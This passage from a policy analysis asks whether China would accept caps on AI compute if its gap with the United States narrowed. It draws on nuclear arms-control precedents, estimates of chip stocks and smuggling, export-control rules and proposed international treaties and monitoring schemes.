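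The arithmetic is less of an obstacle if governments care about being able to retaliate rather than about warhead totals. Three countries with 1,000 survivable warheads each could all retaliate against the other two, whatever the combined numbers. Russia alone already has more stockpiled warheads than the United States, and Washington has tolerated this. The arithmetic becomes an obstacle again if Washington also wants enough warheads to attack Russian and Chinese missiles at the same time, because every loaded silo then increases the number it needs.

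Negotiators could also let each side keep a different advantage, as they did in 1972. China might keep more ICBM launchers and the United States more warheads, so neither would have to call itself inferior. In Kühn (2020), an American, a Russian and a Chinese author all rejected the idea that three-way arms control is impossible, though they thought many of the options would have to wait.

### How far a few cases can be trusted

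These are very few cases, and historians return to SALT I and the naval treaties largely because the rivals agreed to limits. Rivals that reached rough equality without agreeing to limits attract less attention. India and Pakistan have had nuclear stockpiles of similar size for many years. They have agreed not to attack each other's nuclear sites and to announce ballistic missile tests in advance, but they have never limited their arsenals. Including them makes parity seem less likely to lead to limits.

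The Soviet Union was also unusual. Radzinsky notes that its leaders valued numerical parity for its own sake and had largely accepted the political status quo in Europe by the 1970s. China's strategists pay little attention to parity, and its government does not accept the status quo over Taiwan.

One explanation that does fit the naval treaties and SALT I is that a government accepts a limit when it expects to do no better without one. In 1922 Japan expected to lose an arms race, but by the 1930s it thought it could do better without limits. The Soviet Union, which in 1964 expected to catch up, had to worry by 1972 about keeping what it had gained. By this reasoning China will keep refusing limits for now, because it can still improve its position cheaply by loading silos it has already built. But anyone who knows the outcome can find a reason why a government must have expected it. Evidence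 from Chinese documents of what Beijing expects before it decides would make the explanation stronger.

The Soviet example suggests when China might begin to negotiate. Moscow agreed to talks when it had about 900 ICBM launchers and the United States had 1,054, and it added some 700 more before SALT I froze launcher numbers. If China behaved the same way, it would start negotiating limits as its loaded ICBMs approached the American total of 400, perhaps around 2030, and would keep building during the talks. If it had loaded far more than 400 and still refused to discuss a number, SALT I would be a poor guide to its intentions.

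## The gap in AI computing power and China's position on limiting it

American and Soviet negotiators could limit missile launchers in 1972 because they could count them by satellite. A government that wanted to limit advanced AI would also need something to count, and satellite images can't show how capable an AI program is. The obvious choice is compute, the computing power used to train and run AI models, because it comes from physical chips in large buildings that use as much electricity as a city. China has much less compute than the United States, so a limit could lock in its disadvantage, as it feared a nuclear freeze would.

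### Chips, training runs and export controls

An AI model's behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers. Developers set these numbers in a training run, in which many chips process huge amounts of text and other data for weeks or months. Training a leading model now requires tens of thousands of chips, and running it for users requires additional chips.

An AI chip has two main parts. The logic performs the calculations, and high-bandwidth memory, or HBM, stores data beside the logic and supplies it quickly. A manufacturer that runs short of either makes fewer chips. Analysts compare chips by converting them into equivalents of the H100, which the American company Nvidia began shipping in 2022. A chip that can do twice as many calculations per second as an H100 counts as two H100s. This measure ignores memory, networking and software, so it probably overstates the performance of Chinese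 chips, whose software is less mature.

Export controls forbid companies to sell certain goods abroad without a government licence. The United States began using them to restrict sales of AI chips to China in 2022 and has since tightened them. It also restricts sales of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and of the lithography machines that print the densest circuits. These limits make it harder for China to produce good chips of its own.

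### How much computing power each country has

The size of the compute gap depends on whether one counts the total stock, the yearly supply or the largest clusters, which are groups of chips wired together at one site. The figures below all come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware.

| Measure | United States | China | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total stock: share of world compute added since 2022 | 72% | about 10% | 7 to 1 |
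| Yearly supply in 2026: Nvidia and Huawei, in H100 equivalents | 23 million | 880,000 | 26 to 1 |
| Large clusters: Colossus 2 and Horinger, in H100 equivalents | about 1.2 million | 81,000 | 14 to 1 |

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* bases its estimate of total stock on customs records and Chinese production data, so it includes chips that China made itself. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates a lower figure. It puts Chinese companies' share of the world's AI compute at just over 5 per cent at the end of 2025, less than any one of the largest American cloud companies owned, and estimates that this share had fallen over time.

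Much of the difference comes from smuggled chips, which the lower figure leaves out. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the world total at 17.1 million. Adding the median estimate would therefore raise China's share by about 4 percentage points, to about 9 per cent.

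The median would also be about a third of all the AI compute in China, which implies a total of roughly 2 million H100 equivalents. Uncertainty about smuggling alone could put that total anywhere from 1.6 million to 2.9 million. The United States has about 12 million if its 72 per cent share applies to Stanford's world total.

Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts China's share of AI computing power at about 11 per cent, measured by the electricity the chips use. This measure gives more weight to inefficient chips, so China's share is slightly larger than it would be in a count of calculations.

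None of these figures fully covers the chips Chinese companies can use, because they also rent chips in other countries. In *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, the Russian technology site ServerNews (2026) relayed a South China Morning Post report that China would have remote access to about 1 million H100 equivalents abroad in 2026. That would equal half the stock inside China. A limit on each country's compute would have to specify whether rented chips count towards the total of the country that hosts them or the one that uses them.

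### Yearly supply

Huawei is China's leading designer of AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that it will make 1.5 million of them in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. Nvidia will make about four times as many, and its chips are far more powerful. Huawei's best chip of 2026, the Ascend 950, can do about half as many calculations per second as Nvidia's H100 from 2022. Measured in H100 equivalents, Huawei's total output is therefore less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's, and no more than 6 per cent at the extremes of the estimate.

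The two companies do not make up all of either country's supply. Alibaba, Cambricon and others also design AI chips in China, as Google and Amazon do in the United States, and Nvidia sells to buyers worldwide. But adjusting for this would not bring the two countries' supplies close to each other.

China would also make fewer chips than Huawei's 2026 output if it had no foreign parts. About 510,000 of the 1.5 million chips use foreign HBM that Chinese companies stockpiled before American controls took effect in December 2024 or have smuggled in since. Only about 240,000 use Chinese HBM. The other 750,000 have a slower kind of memory, probably Chinese, that limits what they can do well. Epoch AI expects the foreign stockpile to run out this year.

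Legal imports could have added a great deal to China's computing power. The United States approved licences for more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips between December 2025 and May 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). If each was as powerful as Nvidia's H200, which calculates as fast as an H100 but has more memory, together they would match the computing power of all the chips Huawei makes in 2026. But the records, released by a House committee, mark the chips "Approved, not shipped".

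Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, according to a Reuters story in Ya Libnan, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). In November the company announced that it had stopped shipping them, but it did not explain why or say whether it would start again.

The Chinese government has restricted this trade too. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. Those chips would increase China's stock by almost a third. Several large Chinese internet companies had obtained only about 10,000 H200s each. Beijing has also pressed companies to buy Chinese chips, so it appears willing to accept a wider gap now to depend less on American suppliers later.

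Illegal imports are harder to measure. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of such exports to China. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* treats the difference as a likely sign of smuggling. The evidence is indirect, because customs services can also record the same goods differently.

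### The largest clusters

Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee (Cottier, 2026, *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*). Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the site will grow from 81,000 H100 equivalents to 141,000 by early 2028. It would then have about 12 per cent of Colossus 2's current capacity.

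Horinger may not be China's largest cluster, and others are planned. Hart (2026) reports in *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030* that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek plans to install 160,000 Ascend 950DT chips at another site in Inner Mongolia. Each chip has about half the computing power of an H100, so together they would provide roughly 80,000 H100 equivalents, about as much as Horinger has now.

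China's 2 million H100 equivalents could equip a site larger than Colossus 2 if the government could gather most of them in one place. But they belong to many companies and are of different types, which are hard to use together. The gap in clusters is therefore partly due to how China distributes its chips, and the government could narrow it without obtaining more.

A large cluster of Chinese chips is also harder to use. DeepSeek tried to train a model called R2 on Huawei chips but could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. Huawei is trying to make up for weaker chips by connecting more of them, with systems of up to 8,192 chips due at the end of 2026. It is uncertain how well these will work for training, because Huawei has not published some of the figures needed to judge them.

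### The export rules at the end of 2026

The United States still bans sales of its most advanced AI chips to China. Trump met Xi in 2025 and said he would allow sales of the H200 chip to approved customers. Since January 2026, the United States has reviewed applications to sell it one by one.

For most of 2026, Chinese companies could get round the ban by renting chips abroad, because the controls covered the sale of chips to China but not their use over the internet from data centres in countries such as Malaysia. *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse* (Parekh, 2026), citing The Information, reports that Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, got the vast majority of its access to Nvidia chips through data centres outside China, which were vital to training its Kimi K3 model that summer.

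In mid-November the US Commerce Department issued a rule to restrict remote access to American chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the aim as bringing these controls closer to those on shipping chips. (The White House prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence".) Data centres abroad that serve companies from China and several other countries must now identify the end users. Sales of chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil need additional licences, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). Parekh writes that existing data centres have 90 days to obtain a licence. Moonshot has already abandoned a $150 million deal to use Nvidia chips in Indonesia.

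The rule's effect will depend on enforcement. Chinese companies could evade it by renting computing power through intermediaries, much as smugglers have used false customs declarations. Politics could also weaken enforcement. When asked about a delay in restricting one company suspected of diverting chips, Trump said the United States had a very good relationship with China and he understood both sides of the argument.

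### Where the gap is heading by 2028

The most detailed forecasts suggest that chips made in China will not narrow the gap with the United States much by 2028.

| Possible source of compute for China | H100 equivalents | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei using only Chinese HBM | just under 1 million made in 2028 | About 1% of Nvidia's output |
| Huawei with ten times as much smuggled HBM as well | about 11 million made in 2028 | About 11% of Nvidia's output |
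| Renting chips abroad, as forecast before the November rule | 2.8 million in use by the end of 2027 | Nearly three times the 2026 level |
| Legal imports of three million H200s | 3 million, once | More than China could make itself until 2028 or 2029 |

Epoch AI calls the smuggling in the second row implausibly large, because it would require illegally buying more than $40 billion of memory. The last row comes from the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which uses it to argue against relaxing the controls. By these estimates, decisions in Washington and Beijing about imports and renting could change China's position by 2028 far more than Huawei's factories will.

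The figures for Huawei's fall from nearly 4 per cent of Nvidia's output to about 1 per cent cover different sets of chips. The lower figure counts only chips with Chinese HBM and leaves out those with foreign HBM or slower memory, which together make up more than four fifths of Huawei's 2026 production. If only chips with Chinese HBM are counted in both years, Nvidia's lead over Huawei narrows from about 200 to 1 in 2026 to about 100 to 1 in 2028. China's memory industry is growing quickly from a very low base.

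But Nvidia's chips are also improving. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to stay about four years behind through 2030 in both chip quality and the total compute it produces. Huawei's manufacturing partner cannot get the best lithography machines, so Huawei has to use larger chips and package more of them together. It plans to stack layers of logic, but not before 2030, two years after Nvidia is due to do so.

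Forecasts for the years after 2028 are more favourable to China. On optimistic assumptions about memory, Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100 equivalents in 2030, about 12 to 18 per cent of what Epoch expects Nvidia to make in 2028. Europe 2031 assumes that China's share of world compute, measured by electricity, will rise to around 15 per cent by 2031. The gap in yearly supply will therefore probably widen or stay about the same until 2028 and could begin to narrow around 2030. China could also match the United States in loaded ICBMs at roughly that time, but it would still be far behind in compute.

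### Why Chinese models are only months behind

The gap between the best American and Chinese models is much smaller. Researchers at DeepSeek estimated in October that it was about three to six months, according to Parekh.

Converting the compute gap into time makes the contrast clearer. If American compute grows by a factor of *g* each year and is *r* times as large as China's, China has what the United States had *t* years ago, where

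*t* = ln *r* / ln *g*

World AI compute has grown by a factor of 3.3 a year since 2022, according to Stanford HAI. If the American stock grew at the same rate, its 7 to 1 lead over China's is equivalent to about 20 months of growth. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of 2.5 a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, the American lead of 26 to 1 in yearly supply is equivalent to about three and a half years.

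Chinese developers have kept their models closer than this partly by renting or smuggling Nvidia chips and by training their models on the answers of the best American ones, a method called distillation. Anthropic and OpenAI, two leading American AI companies, began policing distillation much more aggressively in September. The DeepSeek researchers thought the gap could widen to nine months if distillation were blocked completely.

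Efficient methods have probably helped too, since a company with few chips has a strong reason to get more out of each one. A single training run also uses only part of a country's stock, so China can concentrate its best chips on a few models even though it has far fewer overall.

The compute gap matters even when the gap between models is small, because companies also need chips to test ideas and serve customers. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together, although a shortage of chips is only one possible reason. A government might think China was nearly level if it judged the race by each country's best models, but would think China was far behind if it looked at how widely each country could use them.

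### What Beijing has said about limits on AI

China's government says it supports international rules for AI. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organisation at a conference in Shanghai, and the government published a *Global AI Governance Action Plan*. The plan supports assessing and managing AI's risks, but it also calls for faster expansion of data centres and computing power, including in poorer countries.

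China's domestic plans suggest the same. According to Hart, the industry ministry has set a target of 9,800 exaflops of AI computing capacity by 2030, and $532 billion of investment is planned over five years. (An exaflop is a billion billion calculations per second.) The target would equal 5 million to 10 million H100s, depending on how precise the calculations are. China has roughly 2 million now, so a cap at the present level would require the government to abandon its target, while a cap of 10 million would allow China to meet it in full.

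AI has also become a regular subject of Trump and Xi's meetings. In Washington in September 2026, they agreed to set up a channel on AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), and to discuss a way of notifying each other about AI incidents, according to Mills' *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (2026). Xi said publicly that AI should remain "under human control". But the summit produced no binding agreement, and Trump said he would leave American regulation "exactly where it is".

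The two presidents set out their positions on AI in Shenzhen in November, on the day they and Putin signed the declaration on nuclear war. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on AI safety, while Trump opposed global regulation, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Trump nevertheless told reporters that he and Xi agreed that AI guardrails were good, Reuters reported.

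The most specific result concerned weapons. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This would go further than the understanding Xi reached with President Biden in November 2024, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But it would be hard to verify, because an outsider cannot easily tell whether an officer made a decision or merely approved a machine's recommendation.

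All these steps resemble nuclear risk reduction more than capability limits. A country can keep humans in charge of its weapons and report accidents to its rival while it buys as many chips as it can. Xi's support for them is therefore weak evidence of whether he would accept a compute cap.

Chips came up in Shenzhen as a trade dispute. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that disagreements over AI chips and American export controls remained unresolved. The controls already limit China's compute without its consent and don't limit America's, so Beijing has good reason to ask for their removal before it discusses a cap on both countries.

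Xi declines the talks on nuclear limits that Trump presses for, but he asks for cooperation on AI, where Trump rejects global rules. As long as Washington rejects such rules, Xi can support AI safety in general terms without having to say how much computing power China would be willing to give up.

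## Whether a narrower compute gap would make China likelier to accept caps

Trump rejects international limits on AI, but the heads of several leading American AI companies asked for slower development in September 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei, who runs Anthropic, proposed that companies in democratic countries coordinate first and that their governments then seek an agreement with authoritarian governments. He argued that a coordinated slowdown would allow time for safety work without giving up the American lead, and he urged Washington not to sell advanced chips to China. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) notes that even he thinks the higher forms of global agreement are unlikely.

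Beijing rejected Amodei's proposed AI slowdown within two days. The commerce ministry called his essay further proof that Washington wants "technological hegemony in AI" (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). China has about a seventh as much compute as the United States, so it had good reason to refuse a slowdown that would preserve the American lead. It is less clear how China would respond if it had nearly as much compute as the United States.

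Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib (2026) come closest to addressing this question in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*. They write that China will not agree to a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, so Washington must be ready to threaten "throttling" to get a mutual one. The first claim suggests that a narrower gap would help, but it might also hurt by giving China less to fear from the threat.

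Chinese commentators have mostly discussed American motives. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, said that a leader who finds it harder to stay ahead wants everyone else to slow down (Qi 2026, *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, in the state newspaper Global Times). Xiang Ligang, a technology commentator, complained that Amodei wants China's cooperation while openly seeking to widen the American lead. Both object to a slowdown that protects the leader, so they might object less if there were no lead to protect. But none of the experts Qi quotes says what China would accept if the gap were smaller. Much of the argument therefore has to be inferred from what Wu, Zhao and the others wrote about nuclear warheads.

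### What the proposed caps would limit

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research group, wants governments to prevent anyone from building superintelligence, AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task, until developers can make it safe. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out the group's draft treaty, which the United States and China would lead.

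The draft bans new training runs above 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic calculations a chip performs. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones need neither. If an H100 chip does 500 trillion useful operations a second, a thousand of them would reach the upper limit in about 23 days. Chinese and American developers have already exceeded that limit. DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b about 5 × 10^24.

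To enforce the limits, governments would first have to find the chips. Scher and colleagues suggest using sales records, electricity use, whistleblowers, surprise inspections and intelligence work. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100 equivalents together outside a monitored site, and inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to those sites. At the same speed, 16 H100s could reach the approval threshold in about two weeks but would need four years to reach the banned level. The draft also restricts research into more efficient ways of building general AI, which would let developers do more with the compute they are allowed.

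*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a similar "Compute Pause Button", which would halt training above a set amount of compute. It relies on controls at the few points that the chip supply passes through, including a global registry of compute, checks on buyers and a record of who has held each chip.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) summarises a third proposal, Plan A, from a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project. Under the plan, the United States and China would agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence. They would pause development in 2035, when AI matches top human experts, and restart in 2040. During the pause, each country would declare its compute, and inspectors would count chips and audit data centres. Companies could train models only in audited clusters.

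All three plans limit what countries may train more than they limit how many chips countries may own. A government could also propose limiting the chips themselves, by freezing each country's stock or setting one ceiling for both.

### Three gaps under three kinds of cap

These limits would affect China very differently. Suppose the United States has 12 million H100 equivalents, about its present stock, and China has 1.2 million, 4 million or 10 million. The table uses a ceiling of 6 million for each country and the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP per run.

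| | Gap of 10:1 | Gap of 3:1 | Gap of 1.2:1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's stock before the cap | 1.2 million | 4 million | 10 million |
| **Freeze:** American lead preserved | 10.8 million | 8 million | 2 million |
| **Common ceiling:** American cut | 6 million | 6 million | 6 million |
| **Common ceiling:** effect on China | May add 4.8 million | May add 2 million | Must cut 4 million |
| **Common ceiling:** gap on the first day | 5:1 | 1.5:1 | 1:1 |
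| **Per-run limit:** largest run allowed | Same for both | Same for both | Same for both |
| **Per-run limit:** runs of that size possible at once | US 12,000, China 1,200 | US 12,000, China 4,000 | US 12,000, China 10,000 |

A freeze becomes easier for China to accept as it catches up. If the United States had ten times as many chips, China would be agreeing to stay far behind. If the United States had only 1.2 times as many, China would have just a sixth fewer.

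A common ceiling *M* below the leader's stock *L* improves the follower's relative position, whatever the size of the gap. If the follower's stock *F* is below *M*, the ratio between the two stocks falls at once from *L*/*F* to *M*/*F*, and the follower may keep building until they are equal. If *F* is above *M*, both countries come down to *M* and are equal at once. China therefore does not need to catch up before it would benefit from such a ceiling.

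Catching up would make the ceiling less attractive to China. At 10:1, the ceiling would remove an American lead of 10.8 million H100 equivalents without requiring China to shut any down. At 1.2:1, China would have to shut down 4 million to remove a lead of 2 million. The United States would make the same cut whatever the gap, but it would give up a much smaller lead if the gap were narrower. A narrower gap might therefore do more to change Washington's mind about a common ceiling than Beijing's.

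China would also need enough chips to reach the ceiling. If Huawei made chips at the rate forecast for 2028 using only Chinese memory, China would need about five years to add the 4.8 million in the first column. If American export controls stayed in place, an equal ceiling could leave China behind for most of that time.

A per-run limit would immediately stop either country from training a larger model than the other, though the country with more chips could still run more experiments and serve more customers. While China trails in large clusters, it would lose less from such a limit than the United States, and Scher and colleagues accept that their draft gives up the American lead in AI. Washington has not offered Beijing a per-run limit or a common ceiling, so China's rejection of Amodei's plan is weak evidence of how it would respond to either.

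### Why catching up might help

Goldstein and Salib's objection would be much weaker at a compute ratio of 1.2:1, because a freeze would then leave China only slightly behind. If China reasons about chips as the Soviet Union did about missile launchers, it would refuse a freeze at the present gap but consider one near equality.

Gan's model provides a further reason, although Gan did not design it to explain China's attitude. Two countries have paused AI development, and each can secretly restart. The chance that inspectors discover a restart in time depends on *m*, the average number of discoveries per month, and *w*, the months available to respond. Let *C* be a country's payoff from mutual restraint, *T* its payoff from cheating that nobody answers and *R* its payoff from an open race. Monitoring deters cheating if

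*m* ≥ (1/*w*) ln[(*T* − *R*)/(*C* − *R*)]

Each country will pay for monitoring only up to what it gains from restraint, *C* − *R*. If each unit of *m* costs *η*, that gives an upper limit:

*m* ≤ (*C* − *R*)/*η*

The agreement can work while the minimum is below the maximum. In Gan's model, compute keeps growing during the pause, so a cheating country could catch up faster each month. This shortens the response time and raises the minimum, which eventually exceeds the maximum.

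On Gan's illustrative figures, an agreement can last about 19 months if each country would expect half of the strategic control that an AI race brings, but only about 3 months if the leader would expect 60 per cent. In the second case, the weaker country gains less from restraint, because the agreement preserves its smaller share, and it is more tempted to cheat. A country that catches up therefore gains more from restraint, because it has a larger share to protect.

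A very large gap creates a different problem, because the leader could cheat without fear of a response. By Gan's formula and figures, a country that expected less than a third of the control would not restart its own programme after catching the other cheating, since the cost and extra danger would exceed what it could hope to win. On this reasoning, China needs enough compute to make its threat to resume racing believable. This is the nearest equivalent in AI to Wu's requirement that China be able to retaliate.

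### Why catching up might harden the refusal

A narrower compute gap could make China see caps as an obstacle to further gains, because a country that is gaining on its rival may expect to win. George Chen of the Asia Group, a consultancy, thinks Xi sees AI as a once-in-a-lifetime chance to change the technological balance of power, according to *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026). If so, Xi would have less reason to accept caps when the United States leads by 3:1 than when it leads by 10:1, because he would be closer to overtaking it. Japan, similarly, left the naval treaties as it grew stronger.

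The reaction to Amodei's essay lends this some support. Babic, a professor at the University of Hong Kong, called it an attempt to hang on to a vanishing lead and noted that it appeared just as Chinese models were closing in on American ones. Qi cites a gap of only 2.7 per cent in the performance of the best models. China's progress in models seems to have made Chinese observers more suspicious of a slowdown. But China is still far behind in its total stock of compute, so the episode cannot show how Beijing would react if the two countries were nearly equal in compute.

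In Zhao's account of the nuclear buildup, Beijing believes that China's growing strength has made Washington more cautious. This suggests another reason China might refuse caps. If the compute gap narrowed because the United States relaxed its export controls, Chinese leaders could similarly conclude that pressure had failed and patience had worked. If it narrowed because Huawei solved its memory problem, they might draw a different lesson, but they would hardly be less confident. Zhao has not made this argument about chips.

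An agreement between near equals would also be harder to enforce, even if both wanted it. In Gan's main example, the follower is six months behind and gets 81 per cent of its early progress from ideas that spread from the leader. It gains less from these ideas as it catches up, so it needs 12 months to draw level with a leader that has stopped. A follower that is also six months behind but has as much compute as the leader relies on its own research and needs only 4.4 months. The leader then has much less time to respond, and deterring the follower takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

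At Gan's baseline cost of monitoring, an agreement needs a response time of at least 6.9 months. The follower with less compute meets that condition for 19 months, and the follower with equal compute never does. Halving the cost of monitoring lowers the minimum response time to 3.45 months, so an agreement between near equals could at least begin. The case is invented, but the conflict is real, because catching up gives China more to gain from an agreement and leaves both countries less time to catch cheating. Gan varies compute and control shares separately, so the model does not show which effect is larger.

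Amodei raised a similar concern in a 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast about China and technology. He said he still worried about a race, and particularly about the United States and China being equally matched.

### Export controls as leverage

Supporters of export controls can accept that China dislikes being behind and still oppose letting it catch up. China will agree to a cap only if it prefers the cap to racing, and the controls are making it lose the race. If Washington gave China the chips first, Washington would have nothing left to offer in exchange for a cap.

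Forecasts of the gap allow a rough test. Rhodium Group, an American research firm that studies China, compares the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese companies, including what they rent abroad. Its *Recursive Self-Denial* puts the gap at about 6 to 1 before stricter enforcement takes effect. The table compares a freeze at that ratio with the gap China could expect in 2030 if it waited.

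| American policy | Growth of Chinese chip production | Gap in 2030 | For China, a freeze at 6:1 would be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sells access to chips in deals with Beijing | Strong | 3:1 | Much worse than waiting |
| Sells access to chips in deals with Beijing | Weak | 5:1 | Slightly worse |
| Enforces strict controls | Strong | 5:1 | Slightly worse |
| Enforces strict controls | Weak | 17:1 | Much better |

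Strict controls give Washington a lot of leverage in only one of these cases, the one in which Chinese factories also fall short of expectations. China would then be accepting a freeze at 6:1 to avoid 17:1, as Japan accepted an inferior ratio in 1922 to avoid a race it expected to lose. But a government that believes in its own chip industry would wait, and Beijing has invested heavily in that industry. Rhodium Group thinks the most likely American policy is an inconsistent mix of the two approaches, which would make waiting look even safer.

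Washington has already weakened its bargaining position. In 2025 the Trump administration let Nvidia resume selling a less powerful chip, the H20, to China and presented the decision as leverage in negotiations, according to Rhodium Group. January 2026 rules would let Chinese customers buy up to half as many H200s as Nvidia sells in the United States, according to AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China*. China has accepted no limit on AI in return. The November rule on remote access tightened restrictions, but its effect on Beijing's position is not yet visible.

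Others doubt that the controls ever gave Washington much leverage. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that controls on chips and hardware alone will not stop China from developing advanced AI. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* supports strict controls because they would slow Chinese AI, but expects Beijing to pursue self-sufficiency whatever Washington does, since Beijing knows that its access to American chips could end at any time. A promise to lift the controls would therefore be worth less to China than the present shortage suggests. Beijing's reluctance to let in H200s that Washington had licensed also suggests this.

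To use export controls as leverage, Washington must also convince Beijing that it would lift them in exchange for caps. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* describes the controls as half of a strategy to widen the compute gap, with the other half being American investment at home and partnerships abroad. If widening the gap is the purpose, Washington can't easily trade the controls away, just as it could not easily give up extra warheads it needed to deter Russia. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces the controls partly to "compute governance", the idea that governments can control AI by restricting hardware. Caps rely on the same idea, so Beijing could easily see a cap as an export control it was being asked to agree to.

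Scher and colleagues offer part of a solution. They would aim export controls mainly at countries outside the agreement, and they suggest rewarding members with access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. So the United States could sell China chips that go only to monitored data centres. China would get more compute for its economy, and inspectors would know where the chips were. But if China later expelled the inspectors, it would keep the chips and could catch up with the United States sooner.

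### How far the nuclear comparison holds

In 2026 an American columnist told a counterpart in Beijing that, even after the Cuban missile crisis, Washington and Moscow took more than ten years to start coordinating on nuclear weapons. The counterpart replied that this "did not end well for the Soviet Union", according to Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*. Chinese listeners may therefore not find the precedent reassuring, though one remark is not evidence of policy.

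China can have enough nuclear weapons without matching the United States, since about a sixth of the American stockpile is enough to deter an attack. A sixth of the compute gives it no similar protection, because China's models do nothing to stop American ones from improving. This weakens any forecast based on Wu's argument, in which China becomes secure well before it becomes equal. It also strengthens the forecast based on frozen inferiority, because being behind matters more when no amount of compute is enough. China would then be unlikely to accept a freeze until the gap had nearly closed.

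Rhodium Group describes a dispute over whether AI's growing role in building its successors will give the frontrunner a decisive lead or have gradual effects. The answer affects how much rank matters. If the effects are gradual, models a few months behind the best may be good enough for most purposes, and China could accept second place at less risk. If a small lead is decisive, both countries would be most tempted to cheat when they are nearly level.

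Better algorithms also weaken a fixed compute cap over time. A limit of 1,000 warheads means much the same after ten years, but Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of AI falls to a third each year. After two years, a run of 10^24 FLOP would achieve what today takes 9 × 10^24, which is more than twice what R1 used. After a little over four years, a run at the approval threshold of 10^22 FLOP could match what a run at the ban's threshold of 10^24 achieves today. A single invention can speed this up. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute required by a factor of about seven.

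The draft treaty restricts research for this reason, but inspectors can't count algorithmic advances. A treaty that limited only compute could appeal to China while it was still behind, because it would constrain the resource in which the United States leads and leave Chinese engineers free to make better use of scarce chips. China would gain less from such a treaty as its own stock of chips grew. Algorithmic progress therefore gives China a reason to accept a compute cap sooner, but it also makes any cap less dependable. Both effects weaken the claim that China must catch up before it will accept caps.

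Chips, unlike warheads, serve the civilian economy. The Soviet Union could save money by building fewer missiles, but a country that freezes its compute gives up medical research, industrial software and consumer services. China plans to have several times its current compute by 2030. Each new data centre adds companies and local officials with something to lose from a cap, so this growth could make limits harder to accept. Paul Triolo, of the advisory firm DGA, told Fortune that the vast majority of ordinary Chinese people are very positive about AI.

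How much China would give up under a cap depends on what negotiators choose to measure. In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, a Carnegie Endowment interview (Leicht and Singer, 2026), Leicht discusses how the industry could define a slower pace, mentioning model capabilities, the allocation of compute, and the division of resources between running existing models and developing new ones. A limit on development alone would let China keep expanding its data centres. The draft treaty similarly allows the use of existing models and makes exceptions for narrow applications such as self-driving cars.

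Nuclear inspections might reveal where missiles are, but a larger arsenal makes that knowledge less useful to an attacker. AI inspections might expose algorithms, and building more data centres does not make a stolen algorithm less valuable. Growing strength is therefore less likely to make a country open to inspection in AI than in nuclear weapons. The United States, as the leader, has the most valuable methods to protect, so it may be more reluctant than China to host inspectors while the gap is wide. Near equality would reduce that worry and could make Washington readier to agree.

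Neither country could be sure that it had counted every chip. Epoch AI's lowest and highest estimates of the chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025 differ by 1.3 million H100 equivalents, more than a fifth of the 6 million ceiling in the example. This uncertainty matters even more under a per-run limit, which a country could break with a few thousand hidden chips.

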